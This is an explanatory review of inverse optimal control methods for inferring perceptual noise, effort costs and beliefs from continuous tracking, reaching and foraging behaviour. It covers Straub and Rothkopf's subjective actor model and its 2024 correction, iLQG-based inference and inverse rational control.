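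Once the gains have settled, a researcher can't tell these agents apart from a recording of the dot and the cursor, however long it is. The agents do differ in confidence. Agent A expects its estimate to have an error variance of 1.56, while Agent B expects 2.47. A researcher could ask them how confident they are.

The ambiguity disappears if the researcher assumes, as in the bounded actor model, that people know how the dot moves. With noise of 2 and an assumed step of 1, K must be 0.39, so L is 0.62 and the effort cost is 1. These values are correct for Agent A. For Agent B, the model fits just as well, but the effort cost is wrong by a factor of four.

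### What an unsteady hand reveals

Motor noise can distinguish the two agents without any assumption about their beliefs. When the hand slips, the agent sees that the cursor is in the wrong place and corrects a fraction L of the error in each frame. This correction does not depend on K, because the slip gives no information about the dot. After a slip of 1, Agent A's cursor is off by 0.38 after one frame and 0.15 after two, while Agent B's is off by 0.61 and 0.37. Because Agent B's errors last longer, the two agents' recordings differ statistically if both have motor noise of 1.

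Unfortunately, the researcher doesn't know the sizes of the two kinds of noise either, and this lets another match in. These two agents produce exactly the same distribution of cursor movements:

| | Perceptual noise | Assumed step | Motor noise | Effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent B's double | 2.99 | 1.49 | 0.79 | 1 |

The double's motor errors are smaller and fade faster, but its perceptual noise is higher, and the extra perceptual errors make up the difference at every time lag. Agent A has no such double when its motor noise is 1, although it would have one if its motor noise were lower. So even in this very simple task, motor noise rules out a double in some cases but not in others.

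Changing how well people can see the dot should show which gain is K and which is L, because clearer vision raises K but doesn't change L. If Agent B's perceptual noise drops to 1, K rises from 0.62 to 0.83 while L stays at 0.39. The researcher can't tell the gains apart from either condition alone, but the one that is the same in both has to be L.

The six blob widths in Bonnen's experiment are therefore very useful for separating these explanations. When Straub and Rothkopf reanalyzed the experiment, they fitted a separate perceptual noise for each width but assumed that motor noise, effort cost and uncertainty about the cursor were the same throughout. They describe this assumption as reasonable to a first approximation. It also makes it possible to distinguish effort from a mistaken belief in the example with the dot, so that distinction depends on whether people try equally hard with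 faint blobs and clear ones.

A reviewer of Straub and Rothkopf's paper raised a simpler version of the problem. Infinitely many pairs of perceptual noise and assumed step size give the same Kalman gain, so the reviewer asked how the method could recover the noise of someone with a mistaken belief. Straub and Rothkopf replied that the agent's observations depend on the actual noise but not on the assumed step size, which is the jitter argument from the dot example. That argument works if the researcher knows how much of the jitter comes from the hand, but Agent B and its double show that it doesn't always work. Straub and Rothkopf also ran new simulations to test whether the method could recover all six parameters.

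However good the data are, they can't separate the effort cost from the number that converts an action into cursor movement, because a change in one can exactly offset a change in the other, as with the two people whose mice had different sensitivities. Straub and Rothkopf fixed this number at the duration of one time step, so that an action is a velocity. Under this convention, it makes sense to compare effort costs between people who did the same task, but the absolute value of an effort cost means little.

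### Recovering the parameters of simulated people

For the new simulations, Straub and Rothkopf drew 200 random sets of parameters for the subjective actor, with perceptual noise between 0.5 and 100 and effort costs between 0.05 and 2. Each simulated agent tracked a target in 12-second runs, for a total of 2, 5 or 10 minutes.

After two minutes of tracking, the 95 percent interval for perceptual noise ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. Straub and Rothkopf compare this with earlier simulations of forced-choice experiments, in which 800 trials, or about 20 minutes of work, gave an interval from 0.6 to 1.6 times the true value. They conclude that tracking is at least ten times as efficient.

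That comparison probably overstates tracking's advantage. An interval from 0.8 to 1.3 corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percent. By the earlier calculation for forced-choice tasks, a researcher who always tested the best offset would need about 240 trials for the same precision, or six minutes at the same pace. This would make tracking three times as efficient. Real experimenters don't know the best offset in advance, so the true advantage is probably between the two estimates. Hermann and colleagues, who plan to use the method with psychotherapy patients, expect five minutes of tracking to replace about an hour and a half of forced choices.

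The simulations also provide little evidence about whether two quite different sets of parameter values can fit equally well. An average over 200 agents could hide a few such cases, and a sampling program that starts near one solution may never find the other. The reviewer raised the milder concern that several parameters were correlated in the samples, so that raising one could partly compensate for changing another. Straub and Rothkopf replied that such trade-offs work only within a narrow range. In their example, most of the plausible values for motor noise lay between 0.48 and 0.52, so its correlation with effort cost hardly mattered.

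Straub and Rothkopf also used simulations to test what happens when a researcher fits the wrong model. They generated tracking data from the bounded actor and the subjective actor, with 20 combinations of effort cost and motor noise, and fitted all four of their models to each dataset. The Kalman filter and the optimal actor, which have no effort cost, both overestimated perceptual noise. The Kalman filter overestimated it more because it also has no motor noise. In these two models, only perceptual noise can make responses slow, so fitting them to slow responses inflates the estimate of perceptual noise.

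The bounded and subjective actor models both gave estimates scattered around the true noise, and the model that had generated the data was the most accurate. WAIC comparison also identified the right model every time. Leaving out effort seems to distort the estimate of a person's perceptual noise more than leaving out their mistaken beliefs does. But all of these tests assume that one of the four models is true, so they show that the fitting works without showing whether people behave like any of the models.

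### A comparison that was wrong by a factor of two

Bonnen's three observers also judged the same blobs in a forced-choice task, which provides a rare independent check on the model. If the subjective actor model separates perceptual noise from motor noise, effort and mistaken beliefs, its estimate of perceptual noise should match the estimate from the forced-choice task.

To put the two on the same scale, the researcher has to divide the spread of the forced-choice judgments by √2, because each judgment compares two looks at the blob. Straub and Rothkopf also multiplied by √15 to get the noise for a single frame, which assumes that people average perfectly over the 15 frames of each look.

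In June 2024, almost two years after the paper appeared, Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *Correction*, reported that their program had multiplied by √2 where it should have divided. This made the forced-choice values twice as large as they should have been, so the gap between the two tasks looked half as big as it is. The table gives the tracking estimates as multiples of the forced-choice values:

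| | Subjective actor, five clearer blobs | Kalman filter, five clearer blobs | Subjective actor, faintest blob | Kalman filter, faintest blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 1.20 | 1.73 | 2.20 | 2.93 |
| Corrected | 2.39 | 3.46 | 4.40 | 5.87 |

According to the correction, none of the paper's conclusions changed qualitatively. This is true of the comparison between models. The error didn't affect the fits to the tracking data, and for the five clearer blobs the subjective actor's estimates are still about 30 percent lower than the Kalman filter's, and so closer to the forced-choice values.

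But the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the method "recovers the perceptual thresholds". A discrepancy of a factor of 2.4 doesn't support that, although an average discrepancy of 20 percent would have supported it fairly well. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, modeling the hand and effort removed two thirds of the gap left by the Kalman filter according to the original figures. According to the corrected figures, it removes 30 percent of the gap for the clearer blobs and 16 percent for the faintest.

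The correction also weakens Straub and Rothkopf's argument that the discrepancy is unsurprising because standard psychophysical tasks often disagree with each other too. An early version of their paper cited two hearing studies in which the ratio between forced-choice and yes-no performance was 0.8 and 1.5 times what theory predicts. The reviewer doubted that results about sounds were relevant to blobs, so Straub and Rothkopf removed the numbers but kept the general point. Even if the hearing results are relevant, the true factor is well outside their range, whereas a factor of 1.2 would have been within it.

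The error may have gone unnoticed partly because the result looked right. The reviewer remarked that the Kalman filter's overestimation by a factor of 1.73 agreed with Bonnen's own factor of about two.

The corrected figures still depend on averaging being perfect. If we replace √15 with the factor of about two that Bonnen measured, the subjective actor's estimates for the clearer blobs are about 4.6 times too large, and the Kalman filter's are about 6.7 times too large.

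Researchers can still use tracking to rank stimuli. For all three people, both models' estimates correlated with the forced-choice values at more than 0.88 across blob widths. The abstract of a review by Burge and Bonnen (2025), *Continuous psychophysics: past, present, future*, describes tracking estimates as often similar to traditional ones, where similar can mean either tightly correlated or approximately equal. The data from these three people are good evidence of correlation but not of equality, and the simpler Kalman filter's estimates were already correlated with the forced-choice values.

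### Better predictions of how people move

Stronger evidence for the subjective actor comes from how well it describes people's movements. Straub and Rothkopf simulated tracking with each model's fitted parameters and compared the resulting cross-correlograms with people's real ones. The correlation was 0.86 for the subjective actor and 0.61 for the Kalman filter, which can't reproduce a response that builds up over several frames.

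WAIC also favored the subjective actor for all three people. Straub and Rothkopf converted the scores into Akaike weights, which add up to 1 and give the relative support for each model. The subjective actor's weight was above 0.98 for every person, and the Kalman filter's was too small to distinguish numerically from zero. They call this overwhelming evidence and attribute it to the large amount of data. But when two models are compared, a WAIC difference of only about 8 gives the better one a weight of 0.98, and that is a small difference over the 144,000 frames each person contributed. The weights therefore show clearly which of the four models predicts best, but its improvement over the runner-up could still be small.

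In their reply to the reviewers, Straub and Rothkopf say that adding an effort cost produced the largest improvement in the model comparison and that adding mistaken beliefs produced a smaller one. They thought a Kalman filter with mistaken beliefs was unlikely to do well. They also argued that if it described someone's behavior, the full model would have estimated that person's effort cost and motor noise as near zero, which it didn't do for any of the three people.

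The fitted effort costs and motor noise differed between people. The effort cost covers the physical work of moving and the mental work of paying attention, but it would also reflect other things that slow the hand down, such as motor noise that grows with the size of the movement. This matters for the plan to compare effort costs between patients and healthy people. If anxious patients expected the target to move more than it does, part of that difference in belief could show up as a difference in effort, as it would for Agent B if its beliefs were assumed to be correct. Hermann and colleagues' task uses blobs of different contrast, which should help separate the two.

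### A velocity that the target didn't have

According to the fits, two of Bonnen's three observers tracked the target as if it had a velocity that carried over from frame to frame. For the third observer, the estimate of this velocity component was close to zero.

Expecting a velocity would be an understandable mistake. Most things that people follow with their eyes or hands do keep moving in the same direction for a while, and nobody told the observers' visual systems otherwise. (The observers themselves, all authors of the original study, knew perfectly well how the target moved. If the fits are right, that knowledge didn't reach their hands.)

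Of the four models, only the one with a belief in velocity can make the cursor overshoot the target on average after a jump. In the other three, the cursor approaches the target gradually. But a real hand and mouse have mass, so they can also overshoot for mechanical reasons. A person who has a correct model of the target but overshoots because of inertia might therefore look like someone who expects the target to keep moving. The fit can't rule this out, because in all four models the action changes the cursor's position directly, without inertia.

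An experimenter could test whether the fitted parameter reflects a belief by giving people long practice with a target that really has momentum. If people gradually learn what to expect, the parameter should shift, while the mechanics of the hand should stay the same. That result would be stronger evidence for a belief than a better fit would be.

### Tracking with a finger or the eyes

Two other experiments give some idea of how general the results are. In one of Bonnen's later studies, three people followed a target with a finger, and the target's step size differed between five sets of trials. The subjective actor had the best WAIC for two of the three people. The bounded actor, whose model of the target's motion is correct, did better for the third.

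Straub and Rothkopf also fitted each model to four of the five step sizes and tested its predictions on the one they had left out. This is a harder test than WAIC because the parameters have to predict behavior for a target that wasn't used to fit them. The subjective actor predicted best in every case except one step size for one person. Its estimates of perceptual noise were also the most stable, varying by 0.25 arcminutes from fit to fit, compared with 0.52 for the Kalman filter and 0.60 for the basic LQG model.

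They take this stability as a sign that the subjective actor measures perceptual noise more reliably. It does suggest that the other models' estimates depend on the details of the target's motion, which a measure of eyesight shouldn't. But any two of these fits shared three step sizes, and a stable estimate can still be too high. The experiment had no matching forced-choice task to check whether this one was.

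The other dataset was Knöll and colleagues' recording of gaze in one human, two macaques and a marmoset. Here the target did have a velocity, and it tended to drift back toward the center of the screen, so Straub and Rothkopf changed their model of its motion to match. They also assumed that the viewers knew exactly where they were looking. The subjective actor again performed best, and models with an effort cost did better than those without one. The monkeys are useful additions because nobody could have explained to them what the target would do. The sample is still very small, since across all these experiments the method has been applied to at most seven people and three monkeys.

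### Why the tracking estimates are still too high

The gap between tracking and forced choice has two parts that may have different causes. The tracking estimates are too large by a factor of about 2.4 for the five clearer blobs, and the factor jumps to 4.4 for the faintest. Straub and Rothkopf offer explanations mainly for the jump. They saw nothing like it in simulated data, which suggests that people do something with faint blobs that the model leaves out.

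People may try less hard when the blob is difficult to see, even though they could still locate it. Or the visual system may collect light over a longer time when contrast is low. Either would help explain why people respond later to fainter blobs, but the model can't describe this delay well because it uses the same effort cost and reaction time for every blob width.

A rough calculation shows how delay can be mistaken for perceptual noise. Suppose the dot takes steps of 1 and a person has perceptual noise of 8. Their Kalman gain is then 0.12, and their estimate lags behind the dot by 7.5 frames on average. If the cursor adds a delay of 6 frames (100 milliseconds) that the researcher doesn't know about, the total lag is 13.5 frames. A researcher who attributed all of it to perceptual noise would infer noise of about 14. The real fit also takes jitter into account, and noise of 14 would predict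 more jitter than the person shows, so the estimate would probably fall between 8 and 14, which is enough to account for a good part of the jump.

The factor of 2.4 for clear blobs is harder to explain. A delay longer than 12 frames at every blob width would contribute to it. People may also see less well while tracking, as Ambrosi and colleagues' experiment suggested.

Noise inside the agent's own calculations is another candidate. The ordinary LQG agent updates its estimate without error, whereas *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation with Multiplicative and Internal Noise* allows for random errors in the estimate itself. In the dot example, an observation error of r moves the estimate by only Kr, because the filter discounts it, but an internal error of s moves the estimate by s. So to a researcher who knows K and watches the cursor, internal noise of s looks the same as additional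 perceptual noise of s/K. For the person with perceptual noise of 8 and a gain of about 0.12, internal noise of 1 looks like perceptual noise of 8.5, and the two together look like 11.7. Tracking would be especially vulnerable to this confusion, since gains are normally low when the target is hard to see, while a forced choice about two brief flashes gives internal errors little time to build up.

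*Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior* found some evidence for this in Bonnen's data, where control gains fell. People's estimation gains changed direction along the way, whereas a Kalman filter's would fall steadily. A rise in both sensory and internal noise best explained both patterns. The work is so far only a conference abstract, and it gives no new comparison with the forced-choice thresholds. But if the control gains do fall, L varies with blob width, and Straub and Rothkopf's estimates of effort and belief rely on a false assumption about the people they studied.

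## Nonlinear tasks handled by local linearization

A push on a mouse moves the cursor the same distance anywhere on the screen. This is a large part of why an LQG agent suits tracking tasks, but few everyday movements are so simple. Suppose a person's upper arm and forearm are each 30 centimeters long. Turning the shoulder by 10 degrees moves the hand about 10.5 centimeters if the arm is straight, but only 7.4 centimeters if the elbow is bent at a right angle. The squared distance from the hand to a target is therefore not a quadratic function of the joint angles, and no single matrix B can describe how a given torque moves the hand.

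Steering is also nonlinear. A walker with speed v and heading θ advances by v cos θ along one axis and v sin θ along the other per unit of time, and multiplying the state by a matrix A can't give these products. The observations are nonlinear too if the walker senses the distance and direction of a target instead of its coordinates.

Vision that depends on distance changes the agent's problem more deeply, because it can give the agent a reason to move just to see better, as people do when they walk up to a sign to read it. An agent in an LQG problem never has this reason, because perceptual noise is the same size everywhere and its actions can't affect how its uncertainty changes over time.

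### A linear problem along the recorded path

Outside the LQG case, a mean and a variance no longer fully describe the agent's belief. As Li and Todorov (2007) explain in *Iterative linearization methods for approximately optimal control and estimation*, the optimal estimator then tends to need infinitely many numbers. To avoid this, their iterative LQG (iLQG) method starts with a guess at the agent's actions and computes the path they would produce without noise. Near that path, it approximates the dynamics as linear and the costs as quadratic. This gives an LQG problem for small deviations from the path, and solving it gives a better path. The method repeats these steps until the path stops changing.

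Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, built an inverse method on this idea. The world and the agent's observations can now follow any smooth functions f and h:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, vₜ)

yₜ = h(xₜ, wₜ)

where v and w are Gaussian noise. Because the noise goes through f and h, it can grow with the action or depend on where the agent is. The agent updates the mean of its belief, b, with an extended Kalman filter, which is an ordinary Kalman filter applied to the linearized system, and then acts on it:

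bₜ₊₁ = f(bₜ, uₜ, 0) + Kₜ (yₜ − h(bₜ, 0))

uₜ = ūₜ + mₜ + Lₜ (bₜ − x̄ₜ)

Here x̄ and ū are the states and actions along the path, L corrects deviations from it, and m improves the path itself.

Running iLQG to convergence for every candidate θ would be slow. Unlike the agent, which had to plan the movement, the researcher already has a recording of it. Straub and colleagues therefore linearize around the recorded path and compute L and m in a single backward pass.

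The single-movement example from the section on LQG agents shows how the researcher can then detect a wrong θ. A person closes a gap of 10 at a cost of (10 − u)² + cu², and the researcher records a movement of 5. If the candidate effort cost c is 1, the best movement is 5 and the correction m is zero. If the candidate is 0.25, the best movement is 8, so m is 3, and the recorded movement is improbable unless the agent is very noisy.

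Linearizing also requires the actions, which usually aren't recorded. A camera can record the angles of someone's joints but not the torques their muscles produced. For each frame, the program finds the action that, without noise, would have come closest to producing the next recorded state. It uses these reconstructed actions only to decide where to linearize. When it computes the trajectory likelihood, it treats the actions as unknown and averages over them.

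From here, the calculation follows the LQG case. Belief tracking gives the researcher a Gaussian distribution over b, with covariance M. One frame later, the state and belief have an approximately Gaussian distribution with covariance

Σ = J_b M J_bᵀ + J_v J_vᵀ + J_w J_wᵀ + J_ξ J_ξᵀ

Each J contains the slopes of the next state and belief with respect to one of four sources of uncertainty: the agent's belief, the noise in the dynamics, the perceptual noise, and ξ, optional randomness in the agent's choices. The researcher marginalizes and conditions as before, so one forward pass over the recording gives the likelihood. Linearizing around the data avoids computing gradients through all the repetitions of iLQG, which had led to estimates far from the truth. An average fit took 0.5 to 2.5 minutes on a single processor core, depending on the task.

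The linear approximation is good when the agent's uncertainty is small compared with the curvature of the problem. Suppose someone tries to walk 10 meters straight toward a target, but their sense of direction is typically off by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. They advance 9.95 meters toward it on average, and the linear approximation gives 10. If their typical error is 0.5 radians, they advance only 8.8 meters on average, but the approximation still gives 10.

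### Choices that are random by assumption

Straub and colleagues compared their method with a baseline from inverse reinforcement learning, which explains variable behavior differently. An agent that sees the true state and maximizes its reward should do the same thing whenever it is in the same situation, and people don't. The usual remedy is maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) introduced in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Many policies can reproduce the average features of someone's behavior, such as their average distance from a target. The principle selects the most random of these policies, on the grounds that it adds the fewest assumptions to the data. The agent then chooses actions with probability

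π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

Replacing the logarithm of the sum with a maximum would give the ordinary equations for an optimal policy. With the logarithm, the agent nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random when the options are about equally good. "Causal" means that the entropy of each choice depends only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the entropy of whole trajectories would also include the randomness of the world, so an agent that maximized it would favor actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

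Maximum causal entropy gives every sequence of actions some probability, so a person's mistakes don't rule out the correct reward function. Ziebart and colleagues demonstrated this with five imperfect simulated flights of a helicopter that was supposed to hover. An older method looked for costs that would make the flights optimal, but none existed, so its controller did poorly. The controller based on maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the flights it learned from. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses the principle.

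For the gap of 10 with an effort cost of 1, the formula gives movements with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If we multiply both costs by 100, the mean stays at 5 but the standard deviation falls to 0.05. The overall scale of the costs, which made no difference to an LQG agent, now determines how random this agent's movements are.

How well the agent sees doesn't affect how much the model's choices vary. Suppose a person's estimates of the gap have a standard deviation of 2 around its true size, and they cover half of whatever gap they see. Their movements will then have a standard deviation of 1. But with the weight on the gap fixed at 1, the standard deviation of the model's choices can't exceed 0.71, whatever the effort cost. The fit has to attribute the remaining variability to motor noise, even if the person's hand is perfectly steady.

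The principle was hard to apply to continuous movements because its probabilities depend on every path the agent could have taken. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, solved this for deterministic tasks by considering only paths close to the recorded one. The recorded path then has to be better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Their example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is too long. Straub and colleagues' method also linearizes around the recorded path, so it too needs that path to be only locally optimal.

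Straub and colleagues' baseline also combines maximum causal entropy with linearization. Its likelihood multiplies the probability of each action, given the true state, by the probability of the next state, so it leaves out both the agent's belief and perceptual noise. Maximum causal entropy doesn't require this omission, as Ziebart and colleagues had included partially observable systems among their applications of it. Straub and colleagues' own method can explain variable behavior by both perceptual noise and random action choice, because the optional randomness ξ comes from a maximum causal entropy policy that acts on the belief.

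### Recovery in four simulated tasks

Straub and colleagues tested both methods on four tasks with simulated agents. For each task, they drew 100 sets of parameters and simulated 50 trajectories per set. The unknowns were the effort cost, the penalty on velocity at the end of the movement, the motor noise and the perceptual noise. The table gives the median relative error (the difference between the estimate and the true value, divided by the true value).

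| Task | The agent's goal | Error of the new method | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Bring the hand of a two-joint arm to a target and stop | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Navigation | Walk to a target by turning and changing speed | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | Swing a hanging pendulum upright | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Cart-pole | Move a cart sideways while balancing a pole on it | 0.41 | 3.82 |

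The new method's estimates are good for reaching and the pendulum but rougher for the cart-pole, where half of them were off by more than 41 percent. The baseline's median relative error for navigation was 1.99. An estimate that is too low can't have a relative error above 1, so half of the baseline's navigation estimates were about three times the true value or more. Guessing almost zero for every parameter would give an error of about 1, which is lower than the baseline's error in three of the four tasks.

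But the comparison puts the baseline at some disadvantage. The medians combine all the parameters of a task, including perceptual noise, about which the baseline's likelihood contains no information. The baseline also has to treat the reconstructed actions as real. The program computes those actions to explain the recorded path without noise, so they contain little evidence of motor noise. Straub and colleagues checked this by giving the baseline the true actions, and its estimates of the noise were still poor. The table is therefore good evidence that measuring noise requires a model of it, but weaker evidence about how well the baseline infers costs.

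The reaching and navigation data came from simulated agents, although Straub and colleagues call these human behavioral tasks. The agents planned with iLQG and updated their beliefs with an extended Kalman filter, as the new method assumes. The errors in the table therefore include those from linearizing around the data and from limited data, but not those from a wrong theory of how people plan.

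### A detour toward the light

One test examines behavior that could have two motives. *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations* (Platt, Tedrake and colleagues, 2010) introduced the task. A robot in a partly dark room has to reach a target in the dark without knowing its own exact position. It sees its position best near a light, so moving away from the target first may help. In one of the paper's simulations, the robot started with a wrong estimate of its position, corrected it as it moved into the light, and then went almost straight to the target.

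In Straub and colleagues' version, the light is at a horizontal position of 5, and the agent observes

yₜ = xₜ + σ |xₜ,₁ − 5| wₜ

where xₜ,₁ is its horizontal position and σ sets its perceptual noise. With σ = 0.2, the standard deviation of an observation is 1 at a horizontal position of 0 and 0.2 at a position of 4. One look from 4 is therefore worth 25 looks from 0. Motor noise grows with the size of the movement, and the agent has 50 time steps to minimize

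‖x_T − p‖² + Σₜ [½‖uₜ‖² + c (xₜ,₁ − 5)²]

The first term is the agent's squared final distance from the target p, and the second is effort. Straub and colleagues added the last term, which makes the agent prefer being near the light if c is above zero, even when this doesn't help it see.

An onlooker who watches the agent walk to the light and then to the target can't easily tell whether it made the detour to see better or because it likes being on the right side of the room. Straub and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories of an agent with c = 0 and σ = 0.2, so it made the detour only to see better. They then inferred σ, c and the target position with both methods. Both recovered the target position. The new method also gave values close to the true c and σ, and so correctly attributed the detour to perceptual noise. The baseline estimated the perceptual noise wrongly and attributed the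 detour to a preference for the right side of the room.

The variation between trajectories probably helps to distinguish the two motives. An agent with poor vision in the dark acts on mistaken estimates of its position, so its paths scatter. If the agent saw perfectly and merely liked the light, its paths would differ only because of motor noise.

This experiment seems to have been a response to an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version, whom Straub and colleagues thank for surmising that their method could not infer information-seeking behavior. It answers the objection, but only for one set of parameters. A broader test, with 50 trajectories for each of 100 sets of parameters, had more mixed results. The new method estimated perceptual noise fairly accurately, while the baseline failed completely. But the two methods' estimates of c were comparable, and the baseline was better at finding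 the target.

The broader test therefore doesn't show that the baseline generally infers a preference for the light when an agent goes there only to see better. The test was poorly suited to showing this, because c ranged from 0.01 to 1 and no agent was indifferent to the light. An agent with c = 0.5 incurs a penalty of 4.5 for every time step it spends 3 units away from the light, and either method should easily detect such a strong preference. A fairer test of the headline result would use many agents with c = 0 and different amounts of perceptual noise.

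The explanation of the detour also depends on how the researcher assumes the agent plans. Straub and colleagues simulated a second kind of agent that tracks its position with the same filter but ignores its uncertainty when planning. This agent goes straight to the target unless c is above zero. A researcher who assumed this kind of planning would have to attribute a detour to a liking for the light, even with a perfect model of the agent's vision.

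Even the agent that plans for uncertainty computes its filter gains in advance, from how uncertain it expects to be, and responds only to the mean of its belief during the movement. It therefore can't stay in the light a little longer after several unusually confusing observations. Platt and colleagues' robot plans with both the mean and the variance of its belief, and replans if its estimate strays too far from the plan. Straub and colleagues suggest planners that respond to the variance as a next step.

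### Beliefs with two peaks and other limits

The Gaussian approximation fails when the agent's belief is split between two possibilities. Suppose a person in a dark hallway knows that the exit is 3 meters to the left or 3 meters to the right. The mean of this belief is straight ahead, where there is only a wall, and an agent that acts on the mean will walk into it. A real person would try one side first. Straub and colleagues expect their method to be inaccurate in such cases and propose representing the belief with many sample positions instead.

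The method also probably can't fit behavior in tasks that iLQG can't solve. The researcher has to supply formulas for the dynamics, noise and costs, leaving only their parameters to be inferred. Straub and colleagues doubt that the method would work with many parameters, because the search could stop at a local optimum and different combinations of values may fit equally well. They tested at most four unknowns at a time, fewer than the subjective actor's six. In principle, the unknowns can include the agent's mistaken assumptions about the dynamics, but none of these tests involved an agent with a wrong subjective model.

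Linearizing around the recorded path also requires a recording of the full state. If part of the state is missing, the researcher has to run iLQG to convergence after all, although Straub and colleagues give two ways to compute the gradients in that case. According to *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), inverse optimal control is also highly sensitive to measurement noise and modeling errors, both of which are common in human movement data.

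*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) makes maximum-entropy inference more efficient in continuous tasks. It compares the recorded trajectories with informative ones generated by solving an optimal control problem, instead of with random samples. This speeds up the inference of costs but doesn't add a model of the agent's beliefs.

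Berret and Jean improved the model of the agent instead. Their planner accounts in advance for noisy and delayed feedback, although it still assumes that uncertainty is small and has a single peak. They applied it to the task of holding the forearm in an unstable upright position. The best strategy was to tense opposing muscles together, which stiffens the joint but takes effort and produces no movement. The best amount of tension depended on the quality of the feedback, and longer sensory delays called for a stiffer joint and weaker corrections. Berret and Jean's method computes the best behavior from known costs and noise, so inferring these from a recording would take a further step. A researcher who tried to infer them with a planner that ignores uncertainty could easily conclude from the tensed muscles that the person cared little about effort.

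## Inverse rational control of foraging with discrete states

A food box is either full or empty, so the probability that it is full completely describes an animal's belief about it. This makes it easy to handle beliefs split between two possibilities, which the linearized methods cannot handle. Wu and colleagues developed and named inverse rational control using a foraging task with two such boxes.

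At every time step, an empty box has a fixed chance of filling up (its refill rate), and a full box has a smaller chance of losing its food. The animal can't see inside, but the color of each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it holds food. The animal can wait, walk, or press a button that opens the box in front of it. Food is worth 1, a press costs 0.3, and walking from one box to the other costs 0.4. Halfway between the boxes, the animal can rest for a small reward, which Wu and colleagues think of as grooming. Here θ contains what the animal assumes about the refill rates, the food loss rates and the reliability of the colors, along with its costs and resting reward.

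The two 2018 papers and the longer 2020 paper all studied simulated foragers, not real animals.

### When to open a box

Take a single box without a color cue. If b is the agent's belief that the box is full, one step of waiting changes it to

b′ = ρ(1 − b) + (1 − ε)b

where ρ is the refill rate and ε is the rate at which food disappears. Opening the box resets b to zero whatever the outcome, because the agent has either taken the food or seen that there was none.

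Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse POMDP*, simulated boxes with ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. Suppose that one agent knows these rates and another thinks that ρ is 0.2. Their beliefs rise like this after each opening:

| Steps since opening | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that assumes ρ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Agent that assumes ρ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

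To keep the decision simple, we ignore the other box, discounting and random choice, and assume each agent maximizes its average gain per step. An agent that opens the box every n steps expects to gain (bₙ − 0.3)/n per step. For the agent with the right refill rate, this gain is highest at n = 10, when it is 63 percent sure of finding food. The agent that overestimates the refill rate opens the box every 5 steps, when it is 66 percent sure. The two are about equally confident when they open the box, but the mistaken agent finds food only 40 percent of the time. It expects to gain 0.072 per step but actually gains 0.020, while the agent with the right model gains 0.033.

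A color cue would shift these beliefs by Bayes' rule. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, a box could show five colors, and the reddest was about five times as probable for a full box as for an empty one. Seeing the reddest color would raise a belief from 0.40 to 0.77. The bluest would lower the same initial belief to 0.12, and the middle color would leave it unchanged.

### Fitting beliefs that nobody recorded

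With two boxes, the agent also has to decide where to be, so the calculation needs a computer. Wu and colleagues divide each belief into a limited number of levels, reasoning that an animal would struggle to tell 70 percent confidence from 80 percent. For example, ten levels per box and three locations make 300 combinations. The POMDP then becomes an ordinary decision problem with finitely many states, and standard algorithms can find the value Q(b, a) of every action in each state.

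An agent that always took the best action would switch abruptly from waiting to pressing as θ changed, which would leave the researcher without a gradient to follow. Wu and colleagues therefore let the agent choose with probability

π(a | b) ∝ exp(Q(b, a)/τ)

where the temperature τ sets how random the choices are. This looks like maximum causal entropy, but here the agent values its future options by their average under π and gains nothing from the randomness itself. The simulated agents had a temperature of 0.2, which Wu and colleagues consider small enough for nearly optimal behavior. That seems a little generous. Going by the immediate cost alone, an agent that could only wait or press would press a box it knew to be empty 18 percent of the time.

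Because the model lets the agent's belief drift at random into neighboring levels, the researcher can only infer a probability distribution over it from the observed colors, outcomes and actions. Without this drift, Bayes' rule would determine the belief exactly for a given θ. Wu and colleagues fit the model with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard algorithm that alternates between estimating hidden variables and improving the parameters.

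The expectation step keeps θ fixed and computes the probability of each belief level at each moment. Suppose the agent's belief was equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7, and that under the current θ it would press 20 percent of the time at 0.4 and 60 percent of the time at 0.7. If it pressed, the probability that its belief was 0.7 rises to 75 percent. Belief tracking for LQG agents works in much the same way, but it uses only the past, while the expectation step also uses the agent's later actions.

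The maximization step keeps these probabilities and changes θ to increase the average of

Σₜ [log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ) + log P(bₜ₊₁ | bₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁; θ)]

over the possible beliefs. The part with π scores the agent's choices, and the other part scores the changes in its belief. Costs affect only the choices. Refill rates affect both, because they determine how fast the belief rises and also how much the agent gains by waiting. No formula gives the best θ directly, so the program follows the gradient, which it can compute by solving a set of linear equations. It then returns to the expectation step with the new θ. The trajectory likelihood rises from round to round until it reaches a maximum, though possibly only a local one.

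### Errors that cancel

In the version without color cues, Wu and colleagues fitted the model to 5,000 time steps of one simulated agent:

| | True value | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill rate, box 1 | 0.1 | 0.1225 | +23% |
| Refill rate, box 2 | 0.1 | 0.1256 | +26% |
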